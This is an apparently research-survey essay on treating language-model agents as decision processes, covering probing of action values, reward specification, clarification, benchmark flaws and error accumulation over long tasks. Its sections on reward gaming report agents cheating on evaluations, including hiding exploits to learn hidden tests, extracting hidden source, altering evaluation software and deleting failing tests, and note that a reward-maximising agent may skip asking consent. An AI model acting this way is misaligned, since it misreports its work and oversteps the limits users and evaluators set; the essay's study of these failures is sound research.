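The WebShop figures show more directly that the choices barely followed the decoded values. Qwen2.5-7B preferred the worse product in 51.3% of decisions, and the probe was right in 84.3%. If the model's errors were independent of the probe's, the model would be wrong while the probe was right in 43.2% of decisions, and the actual figure was 43.9%. But the comparisons came only from pages where repeated sampling had produced clicks on different products, so they exclude pages where the model clicked the same product every time.

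With 30 steps instead of 15, GPT-OSS-20B still looped in 53.3% of its WebShop attempts and bought something in only 46.9%. Buying nothing scores zero, and no purchase can score less, so an agent that chose actions for their reward and knew about the step limit would have bought something before its steps ran out.

### What a decodable value proves

A successful probe shows that a value can be calculated from the model's activations, but the model may not have calculated it. In the debugging example, the belief depends only on A's lead over B, which is a simple sum over the readings. A linear probe could therefore recover the belief from any activations that recorded the readings, even if the model had never combined them.

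The grid result is harder to explain this way, because the shortest path around an obstacle is not a simple sum over cells. The probes were also accurate where a detour made the straight-line step count misleading, which suggests that the models had done at least part of the calculation. In WebShop, word overlap between the request and the product description predicted value well, so the probe may have detected similarity to the request.

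Testing whether a value affects the choice requires changing the value and checking whether the choice changes too. The researchers first changed activations along the direction that the probe used to read values. This had limited and inconsistent effects on the choice, which suggests that the decoded value was not what usually drove it.

They then measured how activations differed when the values of actions really differed, for example when the same grid cell was blocked or free. Adding these differences to the activations pushed the models towards the better-valued action more consistently, especially in later layers. Random changes of the same size did not consistently have this effect.

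Finally, they used the probe to choose an action and this second kind of edit to push the model towards that action while it worked. On 100 grid maps, Qwen2.5-7B's success rose from 14% to 30%, GPT-OSS-20B's from 58% to 64%, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 59% to 68%. The two smaller gains could easily be due to chance. The controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the valid move the probe rated highest, so some of the improvement may not come from the edits. In WebShop, the average reward rose by between 0.03 and 0.09.

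For these models and tasks, the evidence counts against a simple form of the strong reading, in which the model computes a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value. Expected results may still have influenced the model's choices, because values could affect them in a way that a linear probe doesn't detect.

All three models are small by 2026 standards, and they had little opportunity to reason because the two Qwen models have no thinking mode and GPT-OSS-20B ran at its lowest reasoning setting. A larger model might compare the likely results of two patches in writing before choosing, and a probe applied before the first word would miss that comparison. Probes and edits also require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most leading systems. Researchers can test the choice directly without that access by changing what a tool's output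 means, as with the diagnostic that names the healthy module.

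## Whether an agent's task defines a reward

A POMDP includes a reward function, but the user of a coding agent only types an instruction such as "make the test pass". On a benchmark, the designers supply the reward by running hidden tests after the attempt and recording 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

In training, developers design a score. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, study assistants that have to find out what a vague user wants. After each turn, the assistant ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is the user's real one. The score for a conversation is

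$$1.5\,\hat{r} - 0.02\,T$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and $\hat{r}$ falls in equal steps from 1, if the assistant ranks the real task first, to 0, if it ranks it last. With these weights, moving the real task from second place to first earns only 0.107, about as much as saving five turns. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on shopping requests with a score of the same form but different settings. Its average on the score above rose from 0.24 to 0.62. But it put the right product first in only 23.6% of conversations, up from 15.2%. Most of the gain came from moving the right product up the ranking without reaching the top.

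An agent's task instruction alone doesn't determine a reward function, and nobody computes a reward in deployment. An analyst can still assign one to compare two agents, and the model keeps the tendencies it learned from its training score.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out when this is true. They represent a goal as preferences between probability distributions over histories, and start from four standard axioms of utility theory.

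- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

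Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a utility $u(h)$ for each history. The reward for adding a step $t$ to the history $h$ can then be the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, and it exists only if a fifth axiom also holds. Utility then has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

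where $t$ is now the first step and $h$ is everything after it. The first step can change how much the rest matters, but it can't reverse which of two continuations is better.

Some ordinary instructions break this rule. Suppose a user asks an agent to indent two files in the same way, with either tabs or spaces. The state records only which file the agent is editing, and $r_i(x)$ is the reward for using style $x$ in file $i$. Each acceptable result has to earn more than each unacceptable one, so the acceptable results must also earn more in total:

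$$r_1(\text{tabs}) + r_2(\text{tabs}) + r_1(\text{spaces}) + r_2(\text{spaces}) > r_1(\text{tabs}) + r_2(\text{spaces}) + r_1(\text{spaces}) + r_2(\text{tabs})$$

Both sides contain the same four numbers, so this is impossible. Discounting the second reward doesn't help.

This is a variant of an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), where the agent must choose a different action in each of two states. The paper also describes a robot whose state is only its position and which must always move in the same direction, though any direction will do. When Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, nearly every setting produced some tasks that no Markov reward could express.

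The indentation problem disappears if the state also records the style of the first file, because the agent can then get a reward of 1 for matching it. A language-model agent's context usually contains its earlier edits, so problems like this rarely arise. But a reward that can depend on the whole history fits almost any goal and doesn't determine which histories to treat alike, which is also the weakness of using the whole history as the state.

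More memory can't repair a violation of the first four axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms. They question completeness in particular, because some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. A software team may have no settled view about how much readability it would give up for speed, but a reward function has to specify that trade-off. *Three Dogmas* recommends considering other languages for goals, including constraints and logical formulas, but doesn't reject rewards altogether. A single pass-or-fail test raises few of these problems.

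### The user's intention as a hidden state

Another approach assumes that the user has a reward function that the agent doesn't know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot share the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, but only the human knows $\theta$, which represents what the human wants. The hidden state is then the pair $(s, \theta)$. Asking the user a question is an informative action, like running the diagnostic, because the answer changes the agent's belief about $\theta$.

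Solving the full game means planning how the human would act under every possible intention. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the number of possible rules for the human at each step as $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$, which is about 9.8 million for five actions and ten intentions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by assuming a fixed model of how users reply, so the agent's problem becomes an ordinary POMDP.

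The instruction "make the test pass" leaves unclear whether the agent may delete the test. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.9 to the user wanting the bug fixed, and 0.1 to the test checking an abandoned feature and the user wanting the test deleted. If the agent can make up to three diagnostic runs without penalty, a repair works with probability 0.896, but it is worth nothing if the test is obsolete. Deletion is worth 1 if the test is obsolete and −1 otherwise.

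| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Repair the code | $0.9 \times 0.896 = 0.81$ |
| Delete the test | $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.80$ |
| Ask, then do what the user wants | $0.9 \times 0.896 + 0.1 = 0.91$, minus the cost of asking |

Asking is worthwhile if the penalty for inconveniencing the user is less than 0.1. But if the user can correct the agent after an unnecessary repair, the agent could repair first and delete the test later if told to. That plan also gives a reward of 0.91, minus the penalty for a correction in one case out of ten. It is better than asking unless the penalty for a correction is more than ten times the penalty for a question.

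Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an agent that makes this comparison. A language model proposes possible intentions and simulates the user's answers, and the agent asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. On household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about one-fifth as many questions. When users asked ambiguous questions but could easily correct its answers, it often answered without asking for clarification. The users were language models, so the results depend on how realistic their replies were.

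Dai and colleagues also tested people in the assistant's role. On fairly specific shopping requests, 50 people identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. There were only five products, and the gap between people and the best model could easily be due to chance. In a more informative test, the models read the conversations that people had conducted, and their median success rose to 49.5%. They could infer the intention from good answers but had not obtained those answers themselves. All the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which may have made them worse at deciding what to ask.

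Coding agents may learn more about a user's intentions from earlier sessions than from one question. *ToM-SWE* (2025) adds a second agent that records the user's goals and preferences. It reports 59.7% success, compared with 18.1% for the coding agent OpenHands. But the comparison uses a benchmark introduced in the same paper, which favours a system designed to use past sessions because it supplies them.

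These models still need the right set of intentions. If the test itself contains a mistake, the user may want neither a repair nor a deletion, and the agent in the example can't represent that possibility. The user's intention can also change during a conversation, making an earlier answer out of date. *IntentRL* (2026) keeps the intention fixed throughout, while *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) lets it change between turns.

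Even an explicit instruction about tests can be ambiguous. In one transcript in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an agent recalls the words "DON'T have to modify" from its instructions about the tests. Literally, this means only that editing the tests is unnecessary, but the agent treats it as a reason to leave them alone and creates a separate test file.

### When the score departs from the intention

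If training rewards a score, the formalism predicts that the agent will pursue the score even where it departs from what the designer intended. For example, a checker that looks only at whether the test suite reports a failure gives 1 for repairing the code and also for deleting the failing test. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues doesn't help, because it concerns preferences over what the designer observes, and the designer observes the same thing in both cases.

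Suppose the agent deletes the test in 1% of attempts, which always scores 1, and otherwise attempts a repair that works half the time. If it learns by imitating its successes, the odds of deletion double each round, and after seven rounds it deletes the test more often than not. If repairs work 89.6% of the time, this takes 42 rounds. Both figures assume that the agent doesn't get better at repairs in the meantime. If so, gaming should spread fastest on tasks the agent can't yet solve properly, which is a more specific prediction than the warning that people and machines game their targets. The prediction also applies to an agent that never thinks about its score.

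In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some attempts, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

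METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

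METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The model's behaviour is the same in every row, so the 24-fold difference between the first and last comes entirely from the choice of reward. A benchmark for comparing capabilities therefore needs a rule about cheating as well as a test of the final answer. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

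The problem occurs in more than one model. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) checked successful attempts on five agent benchmarks for rule violations. Among models released before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, newer ones generally had higher violation rates. Neither this trend nor METR's result shows that training on scores caused the behaviour. A more capable model may find more exploits, and the benchmark configurations differed in whether agents could reach the internet or a repository's history.

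Some experiments try to measure gaming without reading transcripts. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a specification and visible tests of individual features, then runs hidden tests that combine those features. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores were lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of gaming, but an honest programmer can also write features that work on their own but fail when combined.

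*ImpossibleBench* (2025) has a cleaner design. It changes a test so that it contradicts the specification, for example by expecting 5 where the correct answer is 4. An agent that follows the specification must fail the test, so any agent that passes has departed from the stated task. In the running example, an agent facing such a test should report the contradiction, even though the report earns no reward.

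### Checks that reject correct work

A checker can also give 0 to an agent that did what the user asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. An earlier model, o3, had failed to solve any of the 138 consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the 138.

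In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One problem is to make a program use Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that weren't in the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others.

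The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve them without extra information, an agent that solved every other problem would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the remaining failures were a poor measure of ability.

Some models had information that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter, recalled from the software's release notes, that the tests required but the description omitted. The model broke no rule, but it earned its reward by using information about the tests that the task did not provide. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too, after the best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

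### Limits on what the agent may do

A user's instruction not to delete tests could be expressed as a penalty. If the checker catches a deletion with probability $d$ and subtracts $k$, and a repair works with probability 0.896, repair has a higher expected reward than deletion when $dk$ exceeds 0.104. If the checker catches one deletion in ten, the penalty must exceed 1.04. On a harder task, where repairs work only 20% of the time, it must exceed 8. But an agent facing a penalty that large would give up a certain success to avoid a one-in-seven chance of incurring it, so it may avoid legitimate edits that look like violations.

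A reward can't exactly express some limits on how often an agent breaks a rule. Suppose a company allows agents to leave the project folder in at most 1% of attempts. Agent X never leaves and succeeds 80% of the time, while agent Y leaves in 2% of attempts and succeeds 90% of the time. The company prefers X, because Y breaks the limit. Now suppose a third agent, which never leaves the folder, handles half the attempts, and the company chooses X or Y for the rest. With Y, the combined rate is 1%, which is within the limit, so the company now prefers Y for its higher success rate. This reversal violates independence, so even a reward based on the full history can't represent the company's preferences. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about constrained MDPs, which maximise one reward while limiting the expected total of another. A ban that no gain in success can outweigh violates continuity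 instead.

An absolute ban is simpler to put in the harness, which can refuse to delete test files whatever the model has learned. But a ban covers only the actions that someone thought to list. *The Verification Horizon* describes agents that alter the evaluation software, write code that works only for the visible tests, or search online for the published fix. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also used actions that the evaluators' model did not include.

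Other limits depend on permission, which neither a penalty nor a fixed list of banned actions can capture. An agent that is 95% sure the user would approve of deleting a test still doesn't have the user's approval. Even if approval is treated as part of the user's hidden intention, an agent that maximises expected reward will skip the question when it is confident enough and asking would reduce its reward. The harness can instead block the deletion until the history contains the user's consent. This is a rule about the order of events, like requiring a diagnostic before a patch, so a small automaton can enforce it. The designer still has to decide which actions need consent and which messages count as giving it.

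## How errors accumulate over long runs

Suppose every turn of a coding agent's attempt carries the same chance $e$ of a mistake that ruins the attempt, whatever happened earlier. The agent then gets through $T$ turns with probability

$$(1-e)^T$$

An agent with a 1% risk of failure per turn has about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns and a 37% chance of completing 100. To complete 100 turns 99% of the time, it would need to reduce that risk to 0.01% per turn.

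This calculation often overstates the danger, because many turns can't ruin an attempt. If only 5 turns out of 50 are critical in Pernot and Retault's sense, a 1% risk of failure at each leaves a 95% chance of success, compared with 61% if all 50 carry that risk.

The formula also rules out recovery, although a coding agent can rerun the test, see that it still fails and undo its last edit. Suppose the agent goes off track with probability $e$ on each turn, and an agent that is off track gets back with probability $r$. After $T$ turns, it is on track with probability

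$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^T$$

Without recovery ($r = 0$), this reduces to the first formula. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.2$, the probability that the agent is on track after 100 turns is 0.95, compared with 0.37 without recovery, and it barely changes in longer runs.

### A bound from imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that such a policy may copy the expert well in situations the expert visits but behave badly in others, and that its first mistake can lead it into a situation the expert never visited. For instance, a coding agent that breaks the build by editing the wrong module may then face a repository unlike any in its demonstrations.

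Let each wrong action cost 1. Let $e_t$ be the probability of a wrong action at step $t$ in the expert's situations, and let $e$ be its average over all $T$ steps. In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is also wrong, so a mistake costs at most $T$ in total. Therefore

$$\text{expected extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,T \;=\; eT^2$$

For $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10 wrong actions. If mistakes do not displace the agent, the expected number of wrong actions is $eT = 0.1$.

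An agent can reach the bound. If it errs on the first step of a 100-step run with probability 0.1 and would never err later in a familiar situation, its average risk of error per step is 0.001 and its worst-case expected loss is 10. If the risk is instead 0.001 at every step, the worst-case expected loss is about 4.9.

The figure of 0.1 applies if the agent is back in a familiar situation one step after a mistake, while the bound of 10 holds even if it never returns to one. With partial recovery, the result is in between. For example, if the risk of a mistake is the same at every familiar step and each mistake leads to at most five wrong actions, the expected number of wrong actions is at most 0.5.

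In all these cases with a constant risk, the chance of making no mistakes is the same, about 90%. If any mistake means failure, the quadratic bound therefore adds no useful information beyond that chance, $(1-e)^T$. The bound is useful when damage adds up, as when an agent deletes one file after another, or when success depends on recovering from mistakes.

The bound is also derived for a policy that learned only from situations the expert encountered. Reinforcement learning on an agent's own attempts exposes it to the situations its mistakes lead to, and can reward it for recovering. This weakens the case for expecting current agents' errors to grow quadratically with the length of a run, though self-delusion could still stop an agent from noticing that it needs to recover.

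### Half-lives

Researchers mostly use METR's time-horizon data to compare these predictions with real agents. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each model, it then fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

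Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of work, given no failure so far. If it is constant per minute of human time, a model with a 50% horizon of $h$ succeeds on a task of length $t$ with probability

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

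A constant hazard also implies that a model's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. His curve fitted the data for six models about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He did not test the fit formally and called the evidence suggestive.

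Ord suggested that agents might have a constant hazard rate because tasks consist of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which should give a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

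### Why the hazard seemed to fall

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after another analyst fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets the direction of the hazard. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on if $k < 1$, and rises if $k > 1$. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. (A $k$ of 0.37 gives people a 22% chance at twelve hours, which fits the earlier observation.)

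The curves give similar predictions near the 50% horizon but very different ones far from it. The table shows what each curve predicts for a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull curve, $k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Longest task with 99% success | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

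METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives horizons at 99% reliability that are about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard, so a lower chance of failure after the first hours is not necessarily the good news it would appear to be. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.9 chance of surviving each hour, and half are hard, with a 0.5 chance. The hazard is constant within each group, but the overall hazard falls because more of the hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly easy ones.

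| Length of task | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 hour | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 hours | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 3 hours | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

The apparent hazard falls because successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the easy group, not because any agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

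Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, makes the point exact. METR's curve has the form

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1 or less, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly this curve. In a model where tasks differ in difficulty but share a Weibull shape $k$, any $k$ at or above $\beta$ produces it too, including values above 1. So the hazard within every task could be rising while the curve across tasks seems to show it falling. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and varied the difficulty. A standard Weibull fit returned a $k$ of 0.53, lower than the typical value of 0.6 that had changed Ord's mind.

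### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once supplies some of the missing information. In the example with two groups, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed with probability

$$\tfrac12(0.9^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.53$$

which is also the chance that a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. With a constant hazard, two runs of one hour carry the same total risk as one run of two hours, whatever the mixture of tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is more dangerous than the first, so two one-hour runs are as risky as a single run of less than two hours.

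In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of length $t$ both succeed equals the chance that one run of length $2^{1/k}t$ succeeds. An estimate of $1/k$ below 1 therefore points to a rising hazard, and an estimate above 1 points to a falling hazard.

Zhao applied this to METR's two public data releases, TH1.0 and TH1.1, which contain 170 and 228 tasks, with 155 in common. The table gives estimates of $1/k$ with 95% intervals for the strongest models. The estimates use only pairs of runs from different batches, because runs in the same batch might succeed or fail together for reasons such as a shared server fault.

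| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.76) | |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.76) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16 to 0.79) | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.61) | |
| Claude 4 Opus | | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

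All five intervals in TH1.0 and three of the five in TH1.1 lie below 1. Across more than 600 estimates for different models and choices of data, no interval lay entirely above 1. Zhao describes this second result as a failure to find evidence of falling hazards, which is weaker than evidence against them.

The estimates depend on several assumptions that the data can't confirm:

- Different runs of a task must be independent once one allows for its difficulty. Using separate batches removes only the correlation within a batch. To bring a TH1.0 estimate up to 1 by itself, the remaining correlation would have to be between 0.57 and 0.77.
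- The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and the decision to rerun a task must not depend on difficulty in a way that changes with length.
- METR's form of curve must describe success across tasks correctly.
- A task that takes a person two hours must carry the same risks as the first two hours of a longer one. METR's data can't test this because they never show one task at two lengths.

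The TH1.1 result also depends on how METR obtained the human times. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1 in the analysis of all tasks and all pairs of runs, but none did in the analysis of only the tasks that people had been timed completing. Zhao also didn't correct for the large number of intervals.

A low value of $1/k$ could also arise because difficulty increases faster than human time, even if mistakes never compounded. The estimates are low because runs of the same task tend to agree. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, two runs would both succeed exactly as often as one, and $1/k$ would be zero. For GPT-5 in TH1.0, $1/k = 0.30$ means a $k$ of about 3.3, so the hazard would have to be nearly five times as high four hours into a task as two hours in. That is a very steep rise to attribute to compounding mistakes, so difficulty is at least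 as plausible an explanation.

Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs. This length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas it would be four times shorter under the constant hazard that the half-life model assumes. Agents are therefore more consistent across runs of the same task than the model implies.

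### Experiments on short and long tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks in four classes of length, from under five minutes of human time to over two hours. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each task and concluded that success falls faster with length than it would if errors were independent. Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task is treated as four times the length of a short one, independent errors would give a success rate of $0.758^4 = 33.0\%$ on long tasks, but the model achieved 22.2%.

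The same rule gives a different impression when applied to all ten models.

| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
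| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than the prediction. Even the shortfall for Qwen3 30B could be due to chance, because its true success rate on short tasks might be as low as 67%, which would predict 20% on long ones. On medium tasks, which Khanal and colleagues treat as twice as long as short ones, six of the ten models fell below the prediction.

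The factor of four is also questionable. Long tasks take people 30 minutes to two hours, at least six times as long as short ones. But human time is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. Some document-processing tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while programming tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. From the shortest class of tasks to the longest, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

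Khanal and colleagues cite early failures as evidence that errors are correlated. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of attempts that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. But errors that accumulate should do most of their harm later in an attempt. A simpler explanation is that the longest tasks are harder from the start. The harness also limited how much text a model could read in one attempt, which could end long attempts even if the model made no mistakes.

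*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner design, which extends the same task either by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by joining several tasks into one. Its benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, success for GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet declined gradually and then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for websites and later for operating systems and databases.

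If the chance of failure were the same at every step, the success rate would shrink by the same proportion with each added step. A slow decline followed by a collapse therefore suggests that later additions do more harm. Mistakes may be compounding, the added steps may be harder, or the agent may have more instructions to keep track of. One way to check is to combine tasks whose separate success rates are known. If an agent completes three tasks separately with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and failures are independent, it should complete all three together with a probability of about 0.50. A much lower result would show that combining the tasks causes additional failures.

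Wang and colleagues also had a language model sort failures into seven categories, one of which is "history error accumulation". In their database example, an agent fails to exclude deleted records from an intermediate table, and every later analysis that uses it is wrong. The language model's labels agreed well with one human expert's on 40 failures ($\kappa = 0.84$, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two experts agreed less with each other ($\kappa = 0.61$). Planning and memory failures became more common as tasks grew longer. These labels help identify what went wrong, but they can't show that an early error made a later one more likely.

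### Errors that follow earlier errors

An agent's mistakes can cluster for two reasons. A hard task can produce errors throughout an attempt without any of them causing another. An error in the context can also make the next one more likely, as when a model continues a careless transcript with more careless work. An experimenter can distinguish these causes by giving the same model the same next step, once after a correct record and once after a record with inserted errors.

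Sinha, Arun and colleagues report the second kind of effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, where models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Zhao counts this among the experiments that directly study what happens within a task, which can't be learned from METR's curves.

Suppose an agent errs with probability 0.01 per turn until its first mistake and 0.05 per turn afterwards. Over 100 turns, it makes about 2.5 errors on average, compared with 1 if mistakes had no effect on later turns. Its chance of making no errors is 37% in both cases, so, as with the imitation-learning bound, a test that counts any error as a failure can't detect the effect. The effect can show up in a test that allows repairs, because after its first mistake the agent is five times as likely to err on each turn, including the turns it spends on repairs.

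A harness that deletes a failed command from the context, as SWE-agent does with syntax errors, removes an example of bad work that the model might imitate. But it can also remove the evidence that the command doesn't work, so the agent may try it again. Replacing the command with a short note, such as "this patch failed the test", might avoid both problems.

### Time horizons in late 2026

METR's original paper found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Poleg's online dashboard, which uses METR's fitted values for 26 models up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. Zhao fitted the TH1.1 data using a different method from METR's official one and found horizons of about 3 hours for o3, 11 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17 hours for GPT-5.2.

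METR publishes its latest measurements on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where TH1.1 is still the current version. But the newest models are difficult to place on the curve. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how METR scored cheating. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) based its capability testing on five difficult tasks, including a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

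Horizons on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary work. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that software can score, and that horizons are much shorter in companies' internal data. OpenAI's figures give this some support. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on those figures, the company's coding agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 50% horizon for this work is therefore probably under four hours.

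OpenAI's agents also complete 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. If those tasks are twice as long on average, a constant hazard would give a success rate of $0.46^2 = 21\%$. The gap could reflect a falling hazard, but it could also come from mixing types of work with different success rates, as in the example with easy and hard tasks. The agents' success rate ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

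### What a decision model adds

Constant hazards, Weibull curves and mixtures of easy and hard tasks account for most of what researchers have measured about long runs. These models don't include actions, observations or rewards, and an engineer could use them to describe how water pumps fail. The fact that longer tasks fail more often is therefore not evidence for describing an agent's work as a POMDP. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

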